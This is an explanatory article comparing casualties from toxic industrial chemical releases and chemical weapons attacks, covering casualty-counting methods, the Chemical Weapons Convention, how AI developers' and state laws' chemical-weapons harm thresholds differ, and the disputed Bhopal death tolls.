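# Casualties from toxic industrial chemical releases and from chemical weapons attacks

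## What is compared and how chemical casualties are counted

A toxic industrial chemical is a poisonous substance that companies make, store or transport in bulk for industrial use, such as chlorine for water treatment or ammonia for fertiliser. When a tank, pipe or railcar fails, its contents can escape as a gas and injure or kill people downwind. A chemical weapons attack is the deliberate use of a chemical's toxicity to harm people, whether the chemical came from a military arsenal or a factory. Both have caused mass casualties. Writers on security often compare them because industry holds toxic chemicals in far larger quantities than most attackers have used.

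The comparison is also relevant to artificial intelligence. Several AI developers have adopted capability thresholds for chemical weapons, which are levels of model ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. The developers are concerned about mass death or injury from a chemical. If sabotaging a chemical facility could cause the same harm, an attacker might not need to make a weapon.

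### Industrial chemicals and warfare agents

Official definitions distinguish toxic industrial chemicals from chemical warfare agents by purpose. *Appendix K. Glossary of Terms*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes a toxic industrial chemical as a toxic or lethal industrial hazard "not designed specifically for military purposes". A chemical warfare agent is a substance that a government or group developed or stockpiled for its toxic effect on people. The standard examples are sarin, which disrupts the nervous system, and sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and airways.

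Warfare agents are generally more toxic than industrial chemicals. Nerve agents block an enzyme that the nervous system needs to switch signals off, and a few milligrams of the most potent ones can kill. Chlorine and phosgene mainly damage the lungs, which fill with fluid. The National Academies' *News & Terrorism* (2004), a fact sheet written with the US Department of Homeland Security, ranks several chemicals by the concentration in air that kills half of a group of laboratory rats in an hour. Sarin is the most toxic on this list, followed by hydrogen cyanide, chlorine, hydrogen chloride, carbon monoxide and ammonia. Rats are probably more susceptible than people, so the order is more useful than the size of the differences between the chemicals.

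Industry, however, has large amounts of chemicals to release. Quantity matters because a gas cloud thins as it spreads, so in the open air it takes a large release to produce many casualties. In the attack that opened modern chemical warfare, on 22 April 1915, German forces released about 160 tonnes of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies' *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, an April 2018 blog post on chemical disarmament, put world chlorine production at more than 55 million tonnes a year. At that rate, industry produces 160 tonnes in under two minutes.

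That figure for world output needs careful interpretation because any one site holds only a fraction of it, an accident may release only part of a site's stock, and most of what escapes is never inhaled. FEMA's *3.3. Toxic Industrial Chemical* argues that the availability of industrial chemicals may make their release, accidental or deliberate, more likely than a release of warfare agents. This argument concerns how often releases happen, not how many people each one kills.

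### Chlorine and the definition by purpose

The categories have overlapped from the start, because the first war gases of 1915 were existing industrial chemicals. FEMA lists 37 industrial chemicals that are dangerous to inhale, but does not claim the list is complete. Five of them (arsine, chlorine, cyanogen chloride, hydrogen cyanide and phosgene) are also among the examples of chemical agents in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

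The Convention deals with the overlap by defining a weapon through purpose. Article II, which the OPCW publishes in full, first defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill people or animals, disable them for a time or injure them permanently by interfering with the processes of life. Every such chemical then counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. There are four permitted purposes:

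- peaceful uses such as industry, agriculture, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Under what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, chlorine at a waterworks is not a chemical weapon as long as the amount is reasonable for treating water. It becomes one when somebody intends to poison people with it, even before any release.

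Chlorine is not listed in the Convention's three Schedules, but it can still count as a chemical weapon. The Schedules list chemicals for declaration and inspection, and the treaty says that they do not define chemical weapons. The Trench gives two reasons for leaving chlorine out: the negotiators of the late 1980s and early 1990s did not expect anyone to use it as a weapon again, and too much of it was traded for any inspection system to handle. The Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad has since used it nearly 350 times, according to *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

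Terms are used less consistently outside the treaty. Madsen's *Overview of Chemical-Warfare Agents*, an entry in a medical manual, calls chlorine, phosgene and cyanide compounds "dual-use agents". PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a United Nations hazard profile, extends "chemical warfare agent" to any chemical used to cause intentional harm. Under that definition, chlorine's category depends on how it is used. It is simpler to classify the substance and the act separately, so that chlorine is always a toxic industrial chemical and its deliberate release against people is a chemical weapons attack.

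The same test applies to sabotage of a chemical plant. The Trench reads the Convention as covering any deliberate release of chlorine intended to hurt people, including terrorism. A bombing raid that hits a chemical works for another reason and releases gas as a side effect is harder to classify. CISS's *Israel Iran tensions expose a blind spot in global chemical nonproliferation*, a 2026 opinion piece from a Pakistani research centre, argues that the Convention does not address such releases. An attack on a chemical facility that exposes people to gas is therefore not always a chemical weapons attack.

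Investigators may also be unable to tell an industrial release from an attack. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) describes a September 2024 incident at the Al-Jaili oil refinery in Sudan, where two witnesses reported a military aircraft overhead, barrel-like objects and then strange odours. They said that about 20 workers developed acute breathing trouble, which would look like the result of an industrial accident without the testimony about the aircraft. Former OPCW officials who interviewed the witnesses judged the symptoms consistent with an irritant or a hazardous chemical, but could not identify it. Harding (2026), in *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used*, reported that the circumstantial case was "very strong". The officials' written report did not conclude that anyone had used a chemical weapon, and Sudan's government denies it.

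### Five counts

A casualty is a person killed or injured in an event, so a casualty total is a poor measure of deaths unless it lists them separately. The OPCW notes that blister agents such as sulfur mustard cause many casualties, but only a small percentage of them are deaths. The totals in news reports and official documents come from five different kinds of count.

**Immediate deaths** occur within hours or days of the release. This is usually the most reliable count because each death has a name and a date, but the compiler still has to choose a cut-off. Mustard symptoms can take up to 24 hours to appear, and chlorine and phosgene act with a delay at lower concentrations. A patient who dies in intensive care after three weeks may be counted or excluded, depending on the cut-off.

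**Later deaths attributed to exposure** are a statistical estimate. Epidemiologists compare deaths among exposed people with the number they would expect without the release, and attribute the excess to the chemical. Some injuries from a single exposure last a lifetime, but the National Academies expect most health effects of a chemical attack to appear quickly, and name mustard as the only known carcinogen among the military agents. A claim of many later deaths therefore needs its own evidence.

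**Hospital admissions** are the patients whom doctors thought ill enough to keep in hospital. The number reflects the severity of injuries fairly well, though it also depends on how many beds a city has and how cautious its doctors are.

**People who sought care** are everyone who went to a clinic, hospital or first-aid post. Many have slight symptoms or none. Göransson Nyberg, Stricklin and Sellström (2011), in *Mass Casualties and Health Care Following the Release of Toxic Chemicals*, treat separating these "worried well" from people who will soon fall ill as a main task of early screening. Separating them afterwards is hard because, for many chemicals, a laboratory has to test blood or urine soon after exposure, and the result seldom predicts how ill the person will become.

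**Population at risk** is the number of people who live in the area that a hypothetical release might reach. Even a plant that has never leaked has a population at risk. Most of these residents would not be harmed in any one release.

Casualty counts for the same release can differ widely. Suppose a storage tank leaks toxic gas for an hour at night. Twelve people die within a week. Hospitals admit 140 patients, and another 2,460 people see a doctor and go home the same day, so 2,600 people seek care in total. Ten years later, epidemiologists trace 5,000 residents of the streets nearest the plant and find 430 deaths since that first week. They would have expected 400 based on death rates in a similar town, and they attribute the other 30 to the gas. Before the leak, the plant's owner had drawn a circle around the tank for the regulator, and 85,000 people lived inside it.

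| Count | Number | A headline it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deaths | 12 | Gas leak kills 12 |
| Later deaths attributed to exposure | 30 | Gas leak toll rises to 42 |
| Hospital admissions | 140 | Gas leak puts 140 in hospital |
| People who sought care | 2,600 | Gas leak injures 2,600 |
| Population at risk | 85,000 | Gas leak endangered 85,000 |

The largest number is about 7,000 times the smallest. The only plainly wrong headline is the one that treats all 2,600 people who saw a doctor as injured, which nobody has shown. Adding the counts together would count some people several times, because some of the dead reached hospital first and nearly all the patients lived inside the circle. The 30 later deaths are much less certain than the 12 immediate ones. In a group with about 430 deaths, chance alone moves the total by roughly 40 in either direction (a 95% interval), so the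 data are consistent with anything from no later deaths to about 70.

Real events show similar gaps. Göransson Nyberg and colleagues cite the 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, which was radiological rather than chemical, as a case of mass screening. A radioactive source left several hundred people with contamination on or in their bodies, four people died, and the authorities screened 112,000. For the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the same review gives more than 14,000 injured and the National Academies give 170,000. Neither source defines what it counted as an injury.

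### What each kind of evidence can show

Casualty records (death certificates, hospital logs, accident inquiries) show what a release did to the people who were there, given the weather and whatever warning they had. Large releases are rare, so the evidence comes mostly from a handful of events, and records from a war zone or an overwhelmed hospital may be poor. Epidemiological studies can detect harm that develops slowly, which these records miss. They require a good comparison group and an estimate of how much each person inhaled, which researchers often have to reconstruct from home addresses.

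In a field trial, researchers release a measured amount of gas at an empty test site and record its concentration at many points downwind. The measurements are direct evidence of how a cloud moves, but they can't be used alone to determine how many people would have died, because nobody lives at the site.

A dispersion model calculates how a released gas spreads and thins out over distance and time. To estimate deaths from the resulting concentrations, the modeller has to assume how many people are in the cloud's path, how long they stay in it, how much protection buildings give and what dose kills. An error in any of these assumptions affects the estimated death toll, even if the model predicts the gas's movement correctly. Models can cover releases that have never happened, which is why planners rely on them.

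Regulatory scenarios use such calculations for a narrower purpose. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Risk Management Program, a facility must analyse a worst-case release scenario, a standardised hypothetical event, and report the population at risk. The rules fix the assumptions, so the results can be compared between sites, but they do not include an estimate of deaths.

A planning scenario is an invented event that officials use to size an emergency response. Göransson Nyberg and colleagues describe a European project that wrote scenarios involving warfare agents, industrial chemicals and radioactive material, as reference cases for working out which diagnostic tests hospitals would need. Planners partly choose how severe the event is, since a mild one would not test the system. The best-known American scenario, a chlorine release with 17,500 deaths, is therefore not a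 forecast, although writers sometimes quote it as one.

### Two questions about sabotage

Whether sabotage of a chemical facility could match the harm that AI developers want to prevent depends on two questions. The first is whether an industrial release can kill on that scale. Physics, toxicology and the accident record provide direct evidence, and a single well-documented disaster can answer the question, because a gas cloud is equally poisonous whether it was released by accident or on purpose.

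Industrial accidents show that a chemical release can cause many casualties, but whether a deliberate release plausibly would is a separate question. Göransson Nyberg and colleagues move from the first point to the second in one sentence, writing that industrial accidents with many casualties highlight the potential impact of a terrorist attack on storage sites or transport vehicles. The accidents do not show how often an attacker would get that result, which depends on whether anyone tries, whether the attempt succeeds and how much gas then reaches people. Most accidental releases kill few people or none, so the worst accident on record is a poor guide to what a typical act of sabotage would do.

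## The harm that AI chemical weapons thresholds are meant to prevent

Whether sabotage could cause as much harm as AI developers want to prevent depends on where the threshold is set, which varies widely between documents. The lowest figure, in the laws of two American states, is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's policy sets the level at thousands of people, and Anthropic compares its upper threshold with the COVID-19 pandemic. Several of the documents give no number.

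### The developers' own thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026), which covers its Claude AI models, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns weapons that are already known and have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them.

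Anthropic does not put a number on catastrophic damages. Elsewhere in the policy, it describes "catastrophic risk" as the risk of the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Hardly any chemical weapon could do that, yet CB-1 explicitly mentions chemical weapons, so "catastrophic" must mean something milder there, though how much milder is unclear. The first version, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of large-scale devastation.

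The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Most groups can't develop such weapons now because they lack the scarce experts needed, and a model reaches CB-2 when it can replace those experts. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With the model, the team could do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

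CB-2 nominally covers chemical weapons, but a footnote sets its severity at events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Countries have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization, and no single chemical release, accidental or deliberate, has killed even a hundredth as many people.

In February 2026 Anthropic used an even stronger comparison, describing damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It changed the text in May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of AI companies' published terms, records that Anthropic considered the revision a clarification. The change makes little difference for chemical weapons, because both versions describe far more damage than such weapons could cause.

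OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's thresholds, defines severe harm in a footnote as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Under this definition, the harm does not all have to come from one incident.

The framework has two capability levels for biology and chemistry. A model has High capability if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It has Critical capability if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also requires them during development for a Critical model.

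These levels may soon change. OpenAI announced on 18 August that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company has continued to use the existing levels. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, applied them to the hacking abilities of its Astra model, and the company classified a biology model under them at the end of October.

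The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, has one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if, in the company's reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The framework does not give a number for that scale. The previous version referred to a "mass casualty event", also without a number.

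### The legal definitions

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes these company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But the two American laws set a numerical threshold for harm that is much lower than OpenAI's.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The casualties can be any mix of dead and seriously injured,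 and the statute does not define serious injury.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured. Amendments in 2026 replaced that threshold with California's definition, so both states now use the same numbers and count injuries. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

OpenAI's account of how it complies with the Californian law is narrower than the law itself. The definition of systemic risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the risk of a model playing a material part in a single incident that causes "greater than 50 fatalities", or losses and damage to property worth $1 billion, but it omits the serious injuries that the law also counts. Because OpenAI writes that its definition "includes" this risk, it may not mean to exclude injuries, but anyone who takes the legal threshold from this document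 will think that it counts deaths and not injuries.

The difference matters a great deal for chemicals because they usually injure many more people than they kill. The imaginary tank leak in the previous section killed 12 people within a week, well short of 50, and put 140 in hospital. If a court accepted even a third of the hospital patients as seriously injured, the casualty total would be around or above the Californian threshold. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people by the usual count, would not meet a threshold based on deaths alone but might meet one that includes serious injuries.

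The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets no numerical threshold for harm. Developers can sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess a list of systemic risks, including the risk that the model enables CBRN attacks or accidents, for instance by making an attack much easier to attempt or much more damaging. Signatories define their own risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and decide which risks are acceptable.

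| Text | Number | What is counted | One incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | None | "Catastrophic damages", not defined | No |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | None; comparison with COVID-19 | Consequences in general | Not stated; the footnote refers to "events" |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Deaths and grave injuries; economic damage | No |
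| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 people, or $1 billion | Deaths; property damage or losses | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN level | None | Expected harm "at severe scale" | No |
| EU Code of Practice | None | Risks from CBRN attacks or accidents | No |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Deaths and serious injuries; property damage | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Deaths and serious injuries; property damage | Yes |

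OpenAI therefore uses two definitions that differ by a factor of about 40, if "thousands" means at least 2,000. The company says its governance framework exists to meet legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic makes a similar separation, declining to adopt any statutory definition in its policy and addressing laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

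Only two of these scales give a number of casualties that a chemical release can be compared with. One is more than 50 casualties in one incident, and the other is casualties in the thousands. A release could easily reach the first without reaching the second.

### Severity and uplift

A threshold combines a number of casualties with uplift, the ability that a model adds to what a person could do without it. A developer's policy on chemical weapons applies only when a model makes an event that kills thousands of people more likely or worse.

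Suppose that D is the number of deaths an event would cause, p₀ is the probability that somebody causes it in a given year without the model, and p₁ is the probability with it. If the model changes only the probability, the expected deaths that it adds are

(p₁ − p₀) × D

If an attack would kill 5,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening each year with or without the model, the model adds (0.01 − 0.01) × 5,000 = 0 expected deaths a year. If a less deadly attack would kill 200 people, but the model raises its annual probability from 1% to 6%, the model adds (0.06 − 0.01) × 200 = 10 expected deaths a year. Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm" describes this increase, and its condition of severe scale sets a minimum for D.

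In practice nobody knows these probabilities. Developers instead describe the help a model gives and choose a baseline to compare it with. For High capability, OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic compares it with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. An early baseline makes the measured uplift larger, because the uplift then includes help that people can already get from other recent models. California's law works the other way in one respect, because it excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

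OpenAI applies a similar filter when it chooses which dangers to track. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria, all of which a capability must meet: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI counts an outcome as novel if it was not already possible with existing tools on that scale, for that kind of attacker and at that cost. A deliberate release that killed thousands of people would be severe, but it would not be novel if the attacker needed no help that a model could give, so it would fall outside the framework.

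The texts also differ on whether they cover sabotage of a chemical facility. OpenAI's High level refers to *creating* known threats, which fits badly with releasing a chemical that a company has already made. CB-1 is wider because it includes obtaining and deploying a weapon, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention an industrial chemical becomes a weapon when somebody intends to poison people with it. California's law covers releasing a weapon as well as creating one. The European Code, whose language OpenAI repeats almost word for word, is the broadest. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and the release of "related weapons or materials".

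None of these documents mentions chemical plants in its definition of a CBRN threat. A developer could reasonably treat help with sabotaging a plant as a chemical weapons risk, or as a cyber risk if the sabotage is digital. OpenAI includes attacks on critical systems in its cyber category. The choice of category affects which tests a developer runs and which requests it blocks.

Developers already treat their leading models as having reached the lower levels. OpenAI classified GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same underlying parameters as its flagship GPT-6 Astra, as High but not Critical in biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Anthropic treats several Claude models, including Mythos 5.1, as having the CB-1 ability, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos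 5.1*. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2.

Developers base these classifications on how much a model could help, and they judge cautiously. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A classification does not mean that anybody has used the model to cause harm on the scale in the table, or that the model could supply the equipment and materials such an attack would require.

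### Chemical and biological weapons

Most developers put chemical and biological weapons under one threshold but do not consider them equally dangerous. OpenAI builds safeguards against both but prioritizes testing models on biology, "due to the higher potential severity of biological threats". A chemical harms only the people it reaches, while an infectious agent can multiply and pass from person to person, so a small release might grow into an epidemic.

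The wording of the levels reflects the same priority. OpenAI's High level names chemical threats, but its example of a Critical threat is biological. The second way to reach Critical is to fully automate the production of a biological threat, so a model that could do this only for a chemical weapon would not meet that condition as written. It might still meet the first condition, which covers any highly dangerous novel threat.

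Much of the published testing is also biological. Infobae reports that the classification of GPT-Rosalind-6 was based partly on a set of biological risk questions that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI calculated a score of 85%, above its indicative threshold of 80% for High capability, by counting every refusal as a correct answer to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide. The score does not show how much the model would help somebody with chemistry, even though the classification covers both fields.

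Similarly, Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 that it ran no internal tests specific to chemical risks because it was putting biology first. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) groups the misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas, which include biological misuse and conventional weapons but not chemical weapons. Anthropic may have found few attempts at chemical misuse, or it may have recorded them under another heading.

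The priority on biology reflects an old objection to grouping the weapons together. In *Erase the Red Line*, a 2013 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist John Mueller argued that chemical weapons should not be called weapons of mass destruction, because gas caused less than 1% of battle deaths even in the First World War. Mueller was writing about military policy in Syria, but his argument also applies to AI thresholds. Few chemical attacks have killed a thousand people, so a policy that starts at thousands of casualties would rarely have applied.

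Part of this objection fails because of how the thresholds are defined. The American state laws set a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, which chemical attacks have passed many times. OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" includes grave injuries, so the worst attacks can reach it even when the deaths alone would not. The objection does hold for CB-2, since nothing in the history of chemical weapons suggests that one could do as much damage as a pandemic.

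A defender of the thresholds could also reply that the attackers on record had no capable AI model to advise them, and that uplift is supposed to measure what such advice would change. This is a fair point about attackers who failed for lack of knowledge. It is weaker for attackers who had too little of a chemical, because advice does not supply tonnes of it. Industrial facilities already hold those quantities, so the death tolls from small or poorly made weapons cannot establish how many people a release from such a facility could kill.

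## Bhopal and its disputed death toll

The deadliest chemical accident on record began on the night of 2–3 December 1984 in Bhopal, the capital of Madhya Pradesh, India. Published death tolls range from about 2,000 to more than 25,000. The low figures count people who died within days, and the high ones add deaths over the next 25 years, which are much harder to attribute to the gas.

The gas came from a pesticide factory run by Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. About 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a raw material for insecticide, escaped from a storage tank between about 12:15 and 3 a.m., according to Dwivedi, Prabhakar and Jain in *Health Effects of the Toxic Gas Leak*, a 2004 report published by the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR). Other estimates range from 27 tonnes, in *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental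 Public Health Disasters*, to 42 tonnes, in the Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims*. The gas spread through crowded districts near the factory, including J.P. Nagar, Kazi Camp, Chola Road and the Railway Colony, where between 100,000 and 200,000 people lived. Nearly all of them were asleep indoors and woke choking, with burning eyes. Nobody had told them that the factory might leak or what to do if it did.

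### The sabotage dispute

Union Carbide attributes the release to sabotage by a disgruntled employee. Ashok Kalelkar of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, which the company had hired to investigate, argued the case in a 1988 conference paper. Critics reply that the company paid for this investigation and has never publicly named the employee.

Indian investigators instead blamed the company. According to *Unsettling Truths, Untold Tales*, Muralidhar's (2004) history of the litigation, the government's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research reported in December 1985 that the plant's design was faulty and that Union Carbide had recklessly disregarded operational safety. Dwivedi and colleagues call the disaster largely man-made and perhaps preventable, and note three earlier gas leaks at the plant in 1982 and 1983.

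The civil case ended in a settlement in 1989, so no trial tested the sabotage claim. In June 2010 a Bhopal court convicted former managers of the Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence. Their appeals were still pending in December 2026, according to the Hindi report *भोपाल गैस त्रासदी में हजारों मौत* (Pateriya, 2026). The convictions do not rule out sabotage, because negligent managers and a saboteur could both have contributed. But the company's case rests on an investigation that it paid for, and most writers treat Bhopal as an accident.

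### The official counts

Indian authorities usually put the number of immediate deaths at 2,259. This is within the range of 2,000 to 2,500 that Dwivedi and colleagues describe as commonly accepted, although 2,500 is called a conservative estimate in the preface to their report. They started from the records of the city authorities and burial grounds for 3–6 December, which show 829 deaths in eleven of the affected wards.

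Records of the deaths were bound to miss people. At the railway station, about a kilometre from the factory, 21 people died within an hour, and passengers and day labourers often had no address in the city. Some families died together, leaving nobody to report their deaths. Thousands of residents fled, and some of them probably died elsewhere. There were also rumours that workers had disposed of many bodies without registering them.

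The government of Madhya Pradesh later confirmed 3,787 deaths, apparently counting those that officials accepted as caused by the gas. Muralidhar gives a similar number, 3,828, but assigns all those deaths to the first day. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, a 2005 review, says the leak killed more than 3,800 people. These figures are probably versions of one official count, so their agreement adds little evidence that the count is accurate.

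In court, the central government has put the death toll at 5,295. This figure comes from the Welfare Commissioner, whose office decided compensation claims, so each death was counted through a legal decision on a family's claim. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court's Curative Order Has Made Justice For Bhopal Gas Tragedy Survivors* explains that the 1989 settlement had assumed 3,000 deaths. In 2010, the government asked for more money to cover the other 2,295. The Week's *Bhopal gas tragedy* reports that survivors' organisations object that the count leaves out everyone who died after 1997.

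Madhya Pradesh gave the same court a figure nearly three times as large. The Week puts it at 15,248 and attributes it to a survey by the state's gas relief department. Sarangi, a campaigner at a clinic for survivors, puts it at 15,342 in the 2012 article *Compensation to Bhopal gas victims* and says it came from claims registered up to 1997.

It is unclear what officials decided about these claims. Muralidhar writes that they had awarded 15,180 death claims by March 2003. *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster*, a list of competing estimates from the campaign group Bhopal Medical Appeal, says that they accepted just over 5,000 of about 15,000. Both could be true if officials paid many families for an injury to the person who died without accepting that the gas had caused the death, but neither source says this.

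Claims are weak evidence of later deaths because many people in a large city die every year from other causes. About 521,000 people lived in the affected wards. At a death rate of 4 per 1,000 a year, close to the highest that the ICMR recorded in its comparison area, about 25,000 of them would have died between 1985 and 1996 even without the leak. A claims officer looking at a death from lung disease in 1992 could seldom tell whether the gas had caused it, and so might reject a real victim or accept someone who would have died anyway.

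The official injury total is closer to a count of everyone exposed than of people seriously injured. By March 2003 officials had awarded compensation for 553,015 injury claims, more than the estimated number of people living in the affected wards on the night of the leak. The government classed over 90% of these injuries as temporary, a classification survivors' groups dispute.

### The medical cohort

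The main evidence on later deaths comes from a study that the ICMR began in January 1985. Nobody had measured the gas in the air, so the researchers used symptoms to classify 36 of the city's 56 wards as affected and 20 as unaffected. They then graded the affected wards by death rates on 3–6 December.

| Area | Residents, December 1984 | Deaths per 1,000, 3–6 December | People in the study, 1985 |
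|---|---|---|---|
| Severely affected | 32,476 | 22 | 26,382 |
| Moderately affected | 71,917 | 1.33 | 34,964 |
| Mildly affected | 416,869 | 0.2 | 18,675 |
| Unaffected (comparison) | 311,642 | Almost none (2 deaths) | 15,931 |

Fieldworkers visited the households every two weeks at first and every six months from 1987, recording deaths and illnesses. The published death rates cover 4 December 1984 to the end of 1993.

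Between 4 and 31 December 1984, 12.6 of every 1,000 males in the severely affected area died, compared with 0.35 in the comparison area. The rates for females were similar. In all of 1985, about 7.5 of every 1,000 males in the severely affected area died. Dwivedi and colleagues describe death rates after 1985 as only marginally higher throughout the exposed area than in the comparison area.

*Delayed Mortality Related to the Bhopal Gas Disaster, 1984-1994* (Van Meter, 2016), a master's thesis at Emory University, reanalysed these data. Over the whole period, people in the severely affected area died at 2.44 times the rate of the comparison group (95% interval 2.07 to 2.89), after adjusting for age and sex. In the moderately affected area the ratio was 1.30 (1.11 to 1.53). Van Meter attributed about 727 deaths to the gas from 4 December 1984 to the end of 1986, about 406 of them in December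 1984 and 322 in the next two years. Much of the excess mortality was among children under ten.

The estimate of 727 deaths leaves out those on 3 December, the deadliest day, because the study had no data for it. It also leaves out any excess deaths in the mildly affected area, because Van Meter merged that area with the comparison group. It is therefore a low estimate of later deaths and is not a total for the disaster.

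The study had other weaknesses, most of which Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge. It covered only people living in households, and the main survey of the first deaths did not begin until August 1985. Some families may have given false answers about their health because compensation was at stake. Where people lived was a rough measure of how much gas they inhaled, because those who shut their doors and windows or covered their faces with wet cloth had much milder symptoms.

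Data collection stopped in 1994. Dwivedi and colleagues describe the study as completed that year, while Sarangi says the ICMR terminated all its research in Bhopal. Neither gives a reason. Down To Earth's *Gassing the truth* quotes Dwivedi, a former director of the research centre, as saying the ICMR took all the findings and computers with it when it left. The report on the first decade did not appear until 2004. According to Van Meter, officials attributed the delay to a long wait for government clearance.

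Van Meter reports a gap in the data for 1994 and 1995, after which two other agencies collected data from 1996 to 2010 with slightly different methods. A new ICMR institute, NIREH, later took over, and its *Annual Report 2015-2016* records the 50th and 51st rounds of the six-monthly survey. The gap and the changes of method make it harder to track a small difference in death rates over decades.

### How the projections reach 23,000 to 25,000

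The highest totals are projections that survivors' groups base on the ICMR study. According to The Week, they argue that the study shows 9,667 deaths attributable to the disaster up to 1994, and that a statistical projection raises this to 23,000 by 2009. Sarangi cites the same study for 12,167 deaths up to 1993 and estimates a total close to 25,000. Sarangi's count of 12,167 is exactly 2,500 higher than the count in The Week, and 2,500 is the usual estimate of immediate deaths, so it probably adds those deaths to a count of later ones.

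The groups' full method is not in either account, but any estimate of this kind has the same basic form:

later deaths = (death rate in the exposed area − death rate in the comparison area) × exposed population × years

A total of 9,667 deaths among 521,262 exposed people over the nine years from 1985 to 1993 would require an average excess of about 2.1 deaths per 1,000 people a year. That rate is plausible for the severely affected area, but only 6% of the exposed population lived there. If all 9,667 deaths had occurred among the roughly 104,000 residents of the severely and moderately affected areas, the excess there would have been more than 10 per 1,000 a year, higher than the total death rate recorded in either area in any of those years.

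Most of the 9,667 deaths must therefore come from the mildly affected area, where the evidence is weakest. The study followed fewer than 5% of its residents. At a death rate of 3 per 1,000, chance alone could shift the difference between this sample and the comparison group by about 1.2 per 1,000 in a single year, which is nearly 500 deaths in either direction among the area's 417,000 residents. Averaging over nine years reduces this error but does not reduce the effect of any lasting difference between the neighbourhoods.

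The timing of deaths also counts against a large effect in the mildly affected area. Van Meter found that the area had a lower death rate than the comparison area in December 1984 and in 1985, when harm from the gas should have been easiest to see. In 1993 its death rate jumped to 9.8 per 1,000 males and 6.4 per 1,000 females. Dwivedi and colleagues trace the jump to deaths among people over 60 but have no obvious explanation for it. Attributing the excess deaths to the gas would add about 1,700 deaths for that year alone, even when measured against the comparison area's highest rates from any year.

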